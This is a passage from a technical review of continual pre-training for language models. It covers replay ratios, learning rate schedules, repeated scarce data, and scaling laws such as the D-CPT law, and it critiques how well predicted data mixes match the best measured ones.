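Changing the learning rate schedule can also reverse the effect of old text on domain loss. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs on this question. The main model has 630 million parameters and had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% were mathematics, so the replay ratio over the whole continuation was 90%, 75% or 52.25%.

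The researchers varied when the mathematics arrived. The run began with web text alone and then switched to a fixed mixture. If the final stage was all mathematics, it was short. If it contained web text too, it had to start earlier to fit in the same number of new tokens. Each cell below gives the lowest domain loss and the replay ratio of the final stage that produced it:

| New tokens in the run | Rate falls throughout | Constant rate | Rate falls from the switch | Rate falls near the end |
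|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.611 at 80% | 1.542 at 0% | 1.539 at 0% | 1.516 at 0% |
| 25% | 1.502 at 60% | 1.472 at 0% | 1.448 at 0% | 1.428 at 0% |
| 47.75% | 1.419 at 30% | 1.422 at 0% | 1.383 at 0% | 1.369 at 0% |

When the learning rate fell throughout the run, replay in the final stage improved the domain loss, as Kotha and Liang had found. Under the other schedules, the best final stage had no replay. In the last column, the rate began to fall only in the last 40% of the mathematics stage.

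Suppose the learning rate falls steadily to a fiftieth of its peak and mathematics makes up 10% of the run. If all the mathematics comes at the end, the model trains on it at an average of 7% of the peak rate. If the same tokens are spread over the second half at 80% replay, the average is 27%. Replay therefore appears to help mainly because mixing in old text lets the new text start earlier, while the learning rate is still high. With a constant rate, starting earlier has no benefit, and the effect of the new text has longer to fade.

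The timing of the learning rate's fall mattered more than the data mixture. At 10% mathematics, replaying web text lowered the domain loss from 1.679 to 1.611 when the rate fell throughout. Delaying the fall lowered the loss to 1.516 with no replay in the final stage. The ranking also reversed in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

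These results concern domain loss. General loss usually rose as the share of replay data in the final stage fell, so replay still protected old abilities. But if a scaling law is fitted to runs with one schedule, its constants depend on that schedule, and the replay ratio it predicts to be best for domain loss may be wrong under another.

### Heavily trained models forget more

In the Wang law, the shift doesn't depend on how long the original training lasted. The right replay ratio may still depend on it, because the shift is measured from the FineWeb curve, which is still falling. A developer notices the rise above the starting loss, which is the shift minus the amount that more FineWeb training would have lowered the loss.

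With the fitted constants, the FineWeb curve would fall by a further 0.100 over a continued run of 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate if the original training lasted 10,000 steps. It would fall by 0.018 if the original training lasted 40,000 steps, and by only 0.003 if it lasted 160,000. If the shift is 0.20, general loss rises by 0.10 in the model first trained for 10,000 steps and by almost 0.20 in the one trained for 160,000. Limiting the rise to 0.10 would require no replay for the first model and a good deal for the second.

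In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, annealing the learning rate to zero each time, and then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics and code. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the damage to performance on web text grew steadily with the length of the original training. Random noise added to the parameters also did more damage to the longer-trained models, so they seem to be more fragile in general.

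For large enough changes, the added damage outweighed the benefit of the longer training. After fine-tuning, OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens than on 2.3 trillion. The researchers didn't see this in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But the larger model had trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter by then, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one, so the difference may be due more to tokens per parameter than to model size.

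Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, ran an experiment closer to continual pre-training. They took versions of OLMo saved at different stages of its original training and trained each one further on medical abstracts mixed with passages about invented people and things. The later versions learned fewer of the invented facts, and their scores on six general benchmarks fell more. Versions from about halfway through the original training ended with the best overall performance.

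The late versions had also trained at the lowest learning rates, so the effects of length and annealing are hard to separate here. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that the model comes to rely on fewer of its parameters and overwrites them when it learns something new. When they strengthened the less active parameters of the final version, it learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than the halfway version.

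None of these fine-tuning and medical runs used replay, so they don't show how much more old text a heavily trained model needs. But they suggest that a replay ratio tuned on a lightly trained model will probably be too low for a heavily trained one, unless a lower learning rate compensates.

The original training also affects the best learning rate. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) measure a model's loss on the continued-training data and estimate how much compute a new model would need to reach that loss from scratch. They add the compute of the planned run and use the total to choose the learning rate and batch size, based on trials on small models. For an 8-billion-parameter model about to train on another 55 billion tokens, this gave a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an average benchmark score of 51.3.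 Ignoring the original training gave twice that learning rate, a smaller batch and a score of 50.4. Counting all the compute of the original training gave a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a score of 51.1.

The last difference is small enough to be noise. The method also estimates that the compute spent on the model's 6 trillion original tokens is equivalent to only about 18 billion tokens of the new run, which is suspiciously little when 82% of the new run is general web text. This estimate is extrapolated from models of 100 and 500 million parameters. The evidence is firmer that treating a pre-trained model as a new one leads to too high a learning rate, which makes forgetting worse. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 on school maths problems at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, against 40.7 at the predicted rate.

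### Adding tokens per parameter to the formula

Goffinet and colleagues measure the length of the original training in pre-training tokens per parameter (PTPP). They trained models of 241 million, 517 million, 1.4 billion and 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic, and stopped at 15, 31 and 279 tokens per parameter. For the largest model, 279 tokens per parameter is about 2.3 trillion tokens. They then continued training on French with 10%, 25% or 50% replay.

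Their formulas start from the D-CPT law, E + A/N^α + B·r^ν/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ, and bring in PTPP, written P here, in three ways:

- The additive form adds F/P^η, which lowers the loss by a fixed amount for a longer-trained model.
- The gated form replaces β with β × (1 − λ·P^ζ/(1 + P^ζ)), which changes how fast the loss falls with each new token. With λ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.25, for example, the exponent is 67% of β at 15 tokens per parameter and 60% at 279.
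- The combined form does both.

In the additive form, P and r appear in separate terms, so the replay ratio that minimises a weighted sum of the losses is the same for every length of original training. In the gated form, P and r interact through B·r^ν/D^β, so the best ratio can change with that length.

The paper defines r as the replay ratio, the share of English and Arabic text, so the French share is 1 − r. But it gives a single formula for both losses and requires C to be positive. If r is also the replay ratio in the French formula, the term C/(r + ε)^γ lowers the French loss as French text becomes scarcer, which would make sense only if C were close to zero. The D-CPT law avoids this problem by using the share of new data in the domain-loss formula. The French fit may do the same, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

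Goffinet and colleagues fitted each form to the runs at 15 and 31 tokens per parameter and predicted the losses at 279. For comparison, they did the same with the plain D-CPT law. They also tried adding 20 measurements from the smallest model at 279, which they call anchors. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss:

| Formula | French, no anchors | French, anchors | English–Arabic, no anchors | English–Arabic, anchors |
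|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.08% | 0.86% | 1.18% | 1.14% |
| Gated | 1.83% | 0.82% | 2.27% | 0.90% |
| Combined | 0.67% | 0.74% | 4.65% | 1.14% |
| D-CPT law | 3.43% | none used | 3.91% | none used |

All three forms beat the D-CPT law on French. On English and Arabic, the combined form was the worst of the four without anchors, even though it was the best on French. This isn't surprising, because the combined form uses four constants to describe the effect of P, and the fit contains only two values of P. Many combinations of constants fit the data at both values but give different predictions at P = 279, nine times further out. A developer who had only the early runs couldn't have known which form to trust for which loss.

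The anchors largely solve this, since every form then has an error of about 1% or less. The smallest model reaches 279 tokens per parameter after 67 billion tokens, about 3% of what the largest one needs. The D-CPT law got no anchors, so the comparison in those columns is unequal. When the researchers fitted it directly to the runs at 279 tokens per parameter, its error on those same runs was 0.16% on French and 0.44% on English and Arabic. Its form can therefore describe any single stage well, but it predicts poorly when constants fitted at one stage are used at another.

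### Planning a run

Goffinet and colleagues use their formulas to plan a French run for the 8.1-billion-parameter model originally trained on 279 tokens per parameter. They allow the English–Arabic loss to rise by 2% and require a French loss of at most 1.8. The shortest run they find that meets both conditions uses 8.9 tokens per parameter at 34% replay, or about 72 billion tokens, of which 25 billion are old.

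The ratio lies between the 25% and 50% they tested, so the formula is interpolating. The forgetting limit is the weaker part of the plan because they predict the English–Arabic loss with the additive form, whose average error was 1.18%, more than half of the 2% allowance. They also chose that form after seeing how it performed at 279.

The paper's definition of forgetting causes a further difficulty, because it subtracts the formula's own value for a run of zero tokens, where the data term is infinite, as in the D-CPT law. If that term is left out, F/P^η cancels, and the formula predicts the same rise for lightly and heavily trained models. Subtracting the measured starting loss instead would make the plan depend on the original training again.

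Even 279 tokens per parameter is modest by current standards. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, so applying these formulas to it would be another long extrapolation. Goffinet and colleagues also don't give the replay ratio that the same plan would produce at 15 or 31 tokens per parameter, which would show how much the length of the original training changes the ratio.

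## What happens when the new data are scarce and must be repeated?

The French run that Goffinet and colleagues planned needs about 47 billion tokens of new text. Many developers have far less: a small language or a company's records may come to a few hundred million tokens, or only a few million. A long run on so little text has to repeat it many times, and the replay ratio affects how many. The D-CPT law and its relatives, like the Chinchilla law, don't account for repetition.

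### How the ratio sets the number of passes

If a run has T tokens in total, a replay ratio of ρ and U distinct tokens of new text, the model goes over the new text (1 − ρ) × T / U times. Suppose a developer has 100 million new tokens and a run fixed at 5 billion. At 20% replay, 4 billion tokens come from the new text, so the model goes over it 40 times. At 80% replay, that falls to 10. The usual range of 5% to 25% gives between 47.5 and 37.5 passes, so it hardly limits repetition, and getting down to 20 passes takes 60% replay.

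If the developer can lengthen the training run, they can choose the number of passes over the new data independently of the replay ratio. With 100 million new tokens, ten passes require a run of 1.25 billion tokens at 20% replay and 5 billion at 80%. The replay ratio then changes only how much old text is mixed in with the new.

Repeating the new text causes overfitting, in which the model memorises particular passages. The domain loss is the training loss on the new text plus a gap, because the model does worse on passages it hasn't seen. Each extra pass lowers the training loss but widens the gap, and the domain loss rises once the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. Replacing some of the passes with old text, or diluting them with it, can therefore lower the domain loss as well as protect the general loss.

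### The same passes among more old text

Kotha and Liang tested dilution in controlled experiments. They trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens, only 4 million of which were distinct tokens of new text. The new text was instruction-following examples (Flan), mathematics (FineMath) or code (StarCoder), and the old text was C4, a web collection with code filtered out. Each training step covers about 4 million tokens, so one pass over the new text takes one of the 1,024 steps. Without replay, the domain loss began to rise after 64 passes, so they used 64 passes throughout.

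When they added replay to the final stage, they shortened the web-only stage before it:

| Replay ratio in the final stage | Web-only steps first | Steps in the final stage | New-text steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 960 | 64 | 64 |
| 25% | 939 | 85 | 64 |
| 50% | 896 | 128 | 64 |
| 75% | 768 | 256 | 64 |
| 87.5% | 512 | 512 | 64 |

Every run contains 960 steps of web text and 64 steps of new text, and only the order differs. Any gain from replay therefore comes from mixing the two kinds of text during training, since replay doesn't reduce repetition or add compute.

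Some replay lowered the domain loss in all three domains. The researchers expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much new text a model without replay would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay ratio, this was 1.87 for Flan, 1.49 for FineMath and 1.09 for StarCoder, so 4 million tokens of Flan with replay gave the same loss as about 7.5 million without it. These figures come from a curve fitted to runs with 4 to 64 million new tokens. The researchers acknowledge some noise in the fit, which might explain much of the small gain for code.

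Code, the domain furthest from C4, also tolerated the least replay. When the aim is to prevent forgetting, however, more distant domains need more replay, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues chose more for German than for English. A developer with a small corpus in an unfamiliar domain may therefore have to choose between more replay, which would help the general loss, and less, which would help the domain loss.

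Kotha and Liang also ran both stages under one learning rate schedule, which stayed flat until the last 10% of the run. The models then tolerated 32 passes, and replay improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.06 for Flan, 1.85 for FineMath and 1.53 for StarCoder. But the schedule had a larger effect than replay. Without replay, training this way was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning a model whose learning rate had already fallen to zero. Developers who download a finished model usually can't get that gain.

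When the researchers could also move some of the new text into the first stage, the best gains over the same baseline rose to 4.80 times for Flan and 2.49 times for FineMath, but stayed at 1.53 times for StarCoder. With three-quarters of the code in the first stage, replay in the final stage no longer helped. Replay is most useful when the model has seen little of the new domain before.

They then tested the idea on existing 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, lengthening training to make room for the old text. One model learned to navigate websites from a limited set of human demonstrations. It scored 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction-following data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. For another model, trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replay raised accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test by up to 2%. These gains are modest, but in Basque a wide range of replay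 ratios produced them.

### Why old text might help

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. The training loss spikes during the first few steps on new text, and their first explanation is that replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. They call this hypothesis vague and say it needs more experiments.

Their other explanation is overfitting, which they illustrate with linear regression in 400 dimensions. The regression first learns one set of 400 coefficients from plentiful data, then learns a slightly different set from a few noisy points. With fewer points than dimensions, it can fit the noise exactly, and its predictions can become worse than random guessing. Mixing in points from the first data set keeps the coefficients near their earlier values and removes much of the damage. The old data act as a regulariser, which is anything that stops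 a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Language models are usually regularised with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The equivalent penalty worked better than replay in the regression, but tuning weight decay in the language models had only a small, noisy effect and did worse than the best replay ratio. The regression therefore shows how replay could help, but not why it beats weight decay in language models.

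The learning rate could also explain part of the gain in the runs with a single schedule, because replay lets training on the new text start before the rate falls, as in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. In that paper, 32 passes over the new text take 32 steps without replay, all within the last 102 steps, when the rate is falling. At 87.5% replay, the same passes take 256 steps, most of them before the rate falls. The learning rate is a weaker explanation for the other runs, because their final stage had its own schedule and completed it at every replay ratio.

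Replay also puts more time between one pass over the new data and the next. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models from scratch on 1 billion distinct tokens and changed only the order of the repeats. Repeating each block of text several times in a row gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it. This contrast is more extreme than the one between 0% and 50% replay, but it shows that the effect of a repeat depends on when it comes.

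### Scarce text in models trained from scratch

Larger experiments on scarce text train a model from scratch on a mix of general and scarce text. The model has no earlier training data to replay, so the share of general text is the counterpart of the replay ratio. Sedova and colleagues found that scarce text stayed useful for 15 to 20 passes, well beyond the rule of thumb of about four for runs that repeat all their data. For a given model, overfitting began after about the same number of passes, whether the repetition came from a large share of scarce text in the mix or from a long run.

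Their best mixes for 50 million tokens of German show that a ratio can mislead when new text is scarce. The best German share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one, and general text made up the rest. But both models trained for about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one's run was more than five times as long, and both shares come to about 20 passes over the German text.

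Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, found something similar in about 1,000 runs that mixed 200 million tokens of Arabic with plentiful English. The best Arabic share fell from 33% to 14% to 10% as the models grew from 380 million to 1.43 billion parameters. But the runs also grew, from 12.2 to 97.3 billion tokens, so the smaller shares didn't mean fewer repeats. The three shares allow up to 20, 20 and 50 passes over the Arabic.

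The same experiments compare English text with ordinary tuning as a way to prevent overfitting:

| Model | Fall in Arabic loss from tuning weight decay and learning rate | Fall in Arabic loss from mixing in English |
|---|---|---|
| 380M | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 600M | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1.43B | 3.1% | 12.9% |

The comparison holds the Arabic data fixed but not the compute. The Arabic-only runs had 20 billion tokens at every size, so at 1.43 billion parameters the mixed run was almost five times as long. At 380 million parameters the mixed run was shorter and still did better, so compute can't explain the whole advantage.

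Adding English lowered the Arabic loss as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text would have. It raised accuracy on a science test translated into Arabic as much as having 2 to 13 times as much would have. Jeha and colleagues conclude that English text also provides knowledge that the small Arabic corpus lacks and that barely affects the loss on Arabic web pages. Kotha and Liang saw a similar difference in Basque. As they used more Basque text, replay improved the loss less but still improved accuracy. A formula that minimizes domain loss may therefore put too little general text in the mix.

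Mixing in general text lowers the loss on the new domain only when the new text is scarce. When Sedova and colleagues used 60 billion tokens of German, enough that no run repeated any, a higher share of German always gave a lower German loss.

### Discounting repeated tokens

Sedova and colleagues turn these findings into a formula. After r passes, they treat U distinct tokens of new text as equivalent to

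U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

tokens seen once, where r₁ is a fitted constant. The first few passes count almost in full and later ones count for less, and the total can never exceed (1 + r₁) × U. They multiply the result by τ, the value of a new-domain token relative to a general one, and add the number of general tokens. The sum, D_eff, is the effective length of the run, and the predicted domain loss for a model of a given size is

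L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

where h is the new-data share and γ is a penalty on it. A longer version adds the model's size. To choose a mix, they calculate the loss for many values of h at the planned run length and take the lowest.

Leaving out γ makes the trade-off easy to see. On pass r, another token of new text is worth τ × e^(−(r − 1)/r₁) general tokens. Repeating it is worthwhile until that value falls to 1, which happens at r = 1 + r₁ × ln τ. With invented constants of τ = 10 and r₁ = 8, the best number is 19.4 passes. For the developer with 100 million new tokens and a run of 5 billion, the same constants give:

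| Replay ratio | Passes over the new text | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Effective length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 9.0 | 9.2B tokens |
| 20% | 40 | 8.9 | 9.9B tokens |
| 60% | 20 | 8.3 | 11.3B tokens |
| 80% | 10 | 6.4 | 10.4B tokens |

Raising replay from 20% to 60% halves the number of passes over the new text and frees 2 billion tokens for general text, while the model learns only slightly less from the new text.

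In a run of 20 billion tokens, 20 passes over the new data would take up only 10% of the total, so the best replay ratio would rise to about 90%. The formula by Gu and colleagues shows the opposite trend, with longer runs tolerating a larger share of new text. Their formula assumes plentiful new text and estimates when general loss stops rising, while this one assumes a fixed supply and minimises domain loss. Whether a developer should raise or lower the replay ratio for a longer run therefore depends on which situation applies.

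The penalty γh lowers the best number of passes and makes it depend on the length of the run. In the experiments, the best number rose steadily as training went on.

### Adding a cost for overfitting

With positive constants, the formula can't describe overfitting during a run. At a fixed share of new text, D_eff grows throughout the run, so the predicted loss keeps falling. But in runs where new text made up a large share of the mix, the measured loss fell and then rose sharply. The penalty γh doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change with the number of passes.

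Any formula that only discounts repeats has this weakness. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted formulas to hundreds of models trained from scratch on up to 16 passes over a single corpus. An earlier discount law underestimated the loss at high numbers of passes. They instead count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate cost to the Chinchilla law:

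L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a fitted constant. With each pass the data term falls and the penalty term rises, so the loss falls to a minimum and then rises. Under this formula, with Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 0.37 for β, doubling the distinct text raises the best number of passes by about 38%. The formula has only one more constant than the Chinchilla law, yet it fitted much better than the discount law, including on the data used to derive that law.

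Chai and Xiong confirmed the problem in 175 runs of their own. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A discount law can't predict this result, and its typical error was 13%, compared with 3% for a law with an added penalty term.

These estimates of harm come from runs that repeat all their text, so they don't carry over directly to a mix of repeated and fresh text. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the text and mixed it with fresh text from the same source, the harm was about a quarter of what their formula implied. A developer who relied on single-corpus runs would therefore overestimate the harm from repetition and replay too much. The result also suggests that fresh text dilutes the effect of repeats even when it comes from the same source and adds no new kind of content.

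Sedova and colleagues compared their formula only with others that also lack an overfitting penalty, so it is still unknown whether adding one would improve the formula's recommendations.

### Tokens wasted by a wrong recommendation

Sedova and colleagues measured how useful the recommendations are by fitting each formula to the first half of the training steps and using it to choose mixes for the second half. They then calculated how many fewer tokens the best mix would have needed to reach the same loss. If the recommended mix needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best mix reaches at 7.4 billion, it wastes 26% of its tokens.

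| Formula | Median waste | Mean waste | Waste in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues' formula | 26% | 34% | 76% or more |
| Each repeat weakens the effect of further training | 31% | 41% | 95% or more |
| No distinction between new and general text | 47% | 59% | 98% or more |
| Repeats count as fresh text | 88% | 73% | 99% or more |

A formula that ignores repetition clearly does worst at the median, because the amount of new text it recommends keeps rising as if the supply were unlimited. The best formula is only slightly better than the runner-up, and wasting a quarter of the compute is a substantial loss.

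The waste looks worse in tokens than it would in loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat late in training and a tiny difference in loss corresponds to billions of tokens. In a related test with two scarce domains, a wide range of repeat counts did at least as well as the best mix trained with 10% less compute. A rough estimate of the best number of passes is often good enough, though the formula can miss badly, as it did in the worst tenth of cases.

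### Continuing from an existing model

The formulas with discounts and overfitting penalties all come from models trained from scratch, which learn the basics of language from the general text. An existing model already knows those basics, so general text should help it less relative to new text. In the formula by Sedova and colleagues, that would mean a larger τ, more passes and less replay. With the invented constants above, raising τ from 10 to 50 raises the best number of passes from 19 to 32 and lowers the replay ratio in the 5-billion-token run from 61% to 35%.

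Kotha and Liang fine-tuned for 64 passes, whereas the models trained from scratch mostly did best at about 20, which fits this pattern. But Kotha and Liang used a much smaller corpus and shorter runs, so this is weak support.

An existing model can also forget general text. The formulas for scarce text minimise only the domain loss, so a developer who lowers the replay ratio because the model was already trained on general text may exceed the limit on forgetting. Kotha and Liang found that replay also reduced the rise in general loss, so the ratio has to keep domain loss low and limit forgetting, and the stricter requirement determines it.

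When new data are scarce, trying several ratios may work better than using a formula, because the runs are short. Ten passes over 200 million tokens, at each of the five ratios in Kotha and Liang's sweep, would take about 33 billion tokens in total. The 27 runs used to fit the D-CPT law for a single domain took about 700 billion.

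## How close do predicted ratios come to the best ones?

Most work on scaling laws scores a formula by how well it predicts loss. Sedova and colleagues also score the mixes their formula recommends, by how many tokens each one wastes. Que and colleagues checked two of their law's recommended ratios against real runs. In chemistry, the recommended ratio was within a fraction of a percentage point of the best one. In music, it had the lowest measured loss, but by a margin too small to mean much, and the recommendation violates the law's own constraints.

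### Predicting a loss and choosing a ratio

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) scores forecasts by prediction error, the gap between predicted and actual performance, and by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of options in which the forecast picks the better one. A forecast that is always too high by the same large amount has a large prediction error but perfect decision accuracy. A forecast with small errors can still pick the worse option if the options differ by less than the errors.

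Neighbouring replay ratios often give nearly the same loss. The typical error of a fit is the standard deviation of the losses times √(1 − R²). The D-CPT law's R² on domain loss in music is 0.9734, so its typical error is 16% of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the error is about 0.005, which is larger than the 0.0027 difference in loss between the best two ratios in the music test below. Errors that affect both ratios equally cancel out, but R² doesn't show how much of the error is shared.

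Que and colleagues also fitted the law to seven of their nine ratios and predicted losses at the other two, repeating this for all 36 possible pairs. The average R² was 0.9964 for general loss and 0.9717 for domain loss. The lowest R² for any domain was 0.9293, for domain loss in music. This test is closer to what a developer needs than a fit to all the data, but it still measures how well the law predicts losses, not how well it predicts the best ratio. It also shows little difference between the formulas, since the plain sum, without the r^η factor, scored 0.9950 for general loss and 0.9673 for domain loss.

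### Chemistry: a limit on forgetting

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model's chemistry run of 10 billion tokens, the law recommended 7.6% replay (92.4% new data). The 3% tolerance allowed a general loss of up to 2.9460. The measured losses were:

| Replay ratio | General loss | Rise from the start | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9052 | 1.6% | 1.7321 |
| 9% | 2.9193 | 2.1% | 1.7312 |
| 8% | 2.9376 | 2.7% | 1.7311 |
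| 7.6% | 2.9445 | 2.9% | 1.7291 |
| 7% | 2.9644 | 3.6% | 1.7279 |
| 6% | 2.9848 | 4.4% | 1.7265 |
| 0% | 3.4667 | 21.2% | 1.7220 |

At 7.6% replay, the law predicted a general loss of 2.9458 and a domain loss of 1.7284, with errors of 0.0013 and 0.0007. The run at 7% exceeded the limit, so the best ratio lies between 7% and 7.6%.

General loss is steep here, changing by roughly 0.02 for each percentage point of replay, which limits how far errors in the loss move the recommended ratio. An error of 0.001 moves it by less than a tenth of a point, and an error of 1%, about 0.029, would move it by about one and a half points.

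The result is also a limited test of the law, because the runs used for fitting already included this model at 0% and 10% replay, so the law only had to interpolate between them. The 7.6% ratio is also below 10%, where the law can wrongly predict whether general loss rises or falls, so a match at 10 billion tokens is weak evidence of a match at 2 billion or 25 billion.

Predicting the ratio precisely brought little benefit in this case. Using 10% replay instead would have raised the domain loss by 0.003 (0.2%) and lowered the general loss by 0.039. The choice of tolerance matters more. Interpolating in the same table gives 9.1% replay for a tolerance of 2% and 6.5% for a tolerance of 4%.

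### Music: using all the scarce text

The music test looks for the lowest domain loss when every run uses all 5 billion tokens of new text. Que and colleagues fitted the law only to measurements with fewer than 2 billion music tokens, and it recommended 26.8% replay (73.2% new data). The measured losses were:

| Replay ratio | Total tokens | Measured domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.0B | 0.7486 |
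| 67% | 15.2B | 0.7495 |
| 50% | 10.0B | 0.7448 |
| 33% | 7.5B | 0.7402 |
| 31% | 7.2B | 0.7387 |
| 29% | 7.0B | 0.7391 |
| 26.8% | 6.8B | 0.7309 |
| 25% | 6.7B | 0.7339 |
| 23% | 6.5B | 0.7336 |
| 20% | 6.3B | 0.7398 |

The recommended ratio has the lowest loss, but the runner-up, 23% replay, is only 0.0027 behind, and the predicted loss of 0.7328 was off by 0.0019. The loss also drops by 0.0082 between 29% and 26.8% replay and rises by 0.0062 between 23% and 20%. A smooth curve like the law's should be almost flat near its minimum, so these jumps are probably run-to-run noise of a few thousandths. Each ratio was measured only once, so the noise isn't averaged out.

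A parabola fitted to all ten losses falls all the way to 20% replay, the lowest ratio tested, rather than reaching a minimum near 26.8%. The measured losses scatter around it by about 0.003, so the evidence that loss rises again at lower ratios comes mostly from the single run at 20%. No run tested 5%, 10% or 15%, which is where most developers would look. The sweep does show that about 25% replay beats 50% or more, and that the extra tokens of heavy replay don't help, since the run at 80% used nearly four times as many tokens and ended with a higher loss.

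### The constraint that rules out the music result

The D-CPT law, as Que and colleagues define it, can't have an optimum at the recommended 26.8% replay with 5 billion new tokens.

Write U for the number of new tokens and r for their share of the run. If the developer uses all the new text, the run has D = U/r tokens, and the domain loss is

E + A/N^α + B·r^(η+β)/U^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

As r rises, the third term grows and the last term shrinks. Both terms curve upward, so their sum has at most one minimum. That minimum lies below r = 1 only if the loss is already rising when r reaches 1, which requires

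B·(η + β)/U^β > γ·C/(1 + ε)^(γ+1)

(The paper derives the same condition, but its printed version has a misplaced exponent.) The law's lower limit on C, set at the first measurement (D_min = 0.131 billion tokens), can be rearranged as

γ·C/(1 + ε)^(γ+1) > B·η/D_min^β

Both conditions can hold only if (η + β)/U^β is greater than η/D_min^β, which means

U < D_min × (1 + β/η)^(1/β)

For any positive β and any η above 1, the multiplier is less than e, or about 2.72. So a law that satisfies the constraint can give a nonzero replay ratio only if U, the supply of new text, is below 0.36 billion tokens. With η = 1.5 and β = 0.3, for example, the limit is 0.24 billion.

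The music corpus was 14 times the upper limit, so the fit behind the 26.8% figure must have either dropped the constraint or applied it from a much longer minimum run, at least 1.84 billion tokens. Either way, the fit tested on music differs from the one in the law's definition.

The constraint is probably too strict, since a requirement at 0.13 billion tokens determines the predicted replay ratio for much longer runs. A developer using this objective should check whether the fitting code enforces the constraint, because that determines whether the predicted ratio is moderate or zero.

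### Errors measured in the ratio itself

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, score forecasts by how far the predicted mix is from the best one. They trained models from scratch on plentiful web text plus a scarce, high-quality source, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. They found the best mix by varying the shares in steps of five percentage points. The share of web text stands in for the replay ratio.

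Their basic forecast takes the best mix from short trials and extrapolates to the full run. Trials at a sixteenth of the full length go wrong because the scarce text repeats a sixteenth as often, which makes a large share of it look good. The remedy is to cut the scarce text to a sixteenth as well, so that the model sees it as many times as in the full run. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model and Wikipedia text, the errors in the web-text share were:

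| Trial lengths used | Tokens per mix, as a share of the full run | Error, ordinary trials | Error, matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 6% | 85 points | 10 points |
| 1/16 and 1/8 | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 44% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 1/16 to 1/2 | 94% | 1 point | 11 points |

A single short trial can give a usable prediction if its repetition matches that of the full run, but adding longer matched trials doesn't reliably improve the prediction. For the smallest model, though, with 30 million parameters, a single matched trial was off by 55 points, compared with 25 for an ordinary one. Ordinary trials become accurate once they cover enough lengths to reveal how the best mix changes with length, but the compute they need soon approaches that of the full run.

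A mix that differs from the best one can still give nearly the same loss. With three sources and a 124-million-parameter model, the mix predicted from four matched trials gave a loss of 2.9195, compared with 2.9182 for the best mix. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues saw occasional bumps in their loss curves, which is why they swept in such small steps. Such bumps make the small dip in the music sweep harder to trust.

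### Fitting a law or searching directly

Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The 150,000 GPU-hours that Que and colleagues used come to about 25,000 for each domain.

The chemistry developer could instead have trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model at five ratios and kept the best. One of the five would have been the final run anyway, so the search adds four runs of 10 billion tokens, which take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or 5% of the compute used for the fit. For the largest fitted model and the longest fitted run, four extra runs would take 28% of that compute. A direct search therefore takes less compute than a new fit for any single run inside the fitted range. The fit takes less compute for a 26-billion-token run only above about 14 billion parameters, and for a 100-billion-token run only above about 3.7 billion. In both cases it has to extrapolate.

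This comparison doesn't account for reuse of a fit. Someone who intends to train several model sizes, or hasn't chosen a run length, can use the same constants for each plan.

To save resources, Que and colleagues propose measuring the loss less often, and mostly early in the run, which hardly affects the fit. As they acknowledge, this saves evaluation and storage, but the model still has to train for all 200,000 steps. By a rough count, all 200 evaluations in a run took about 1% of its compute.

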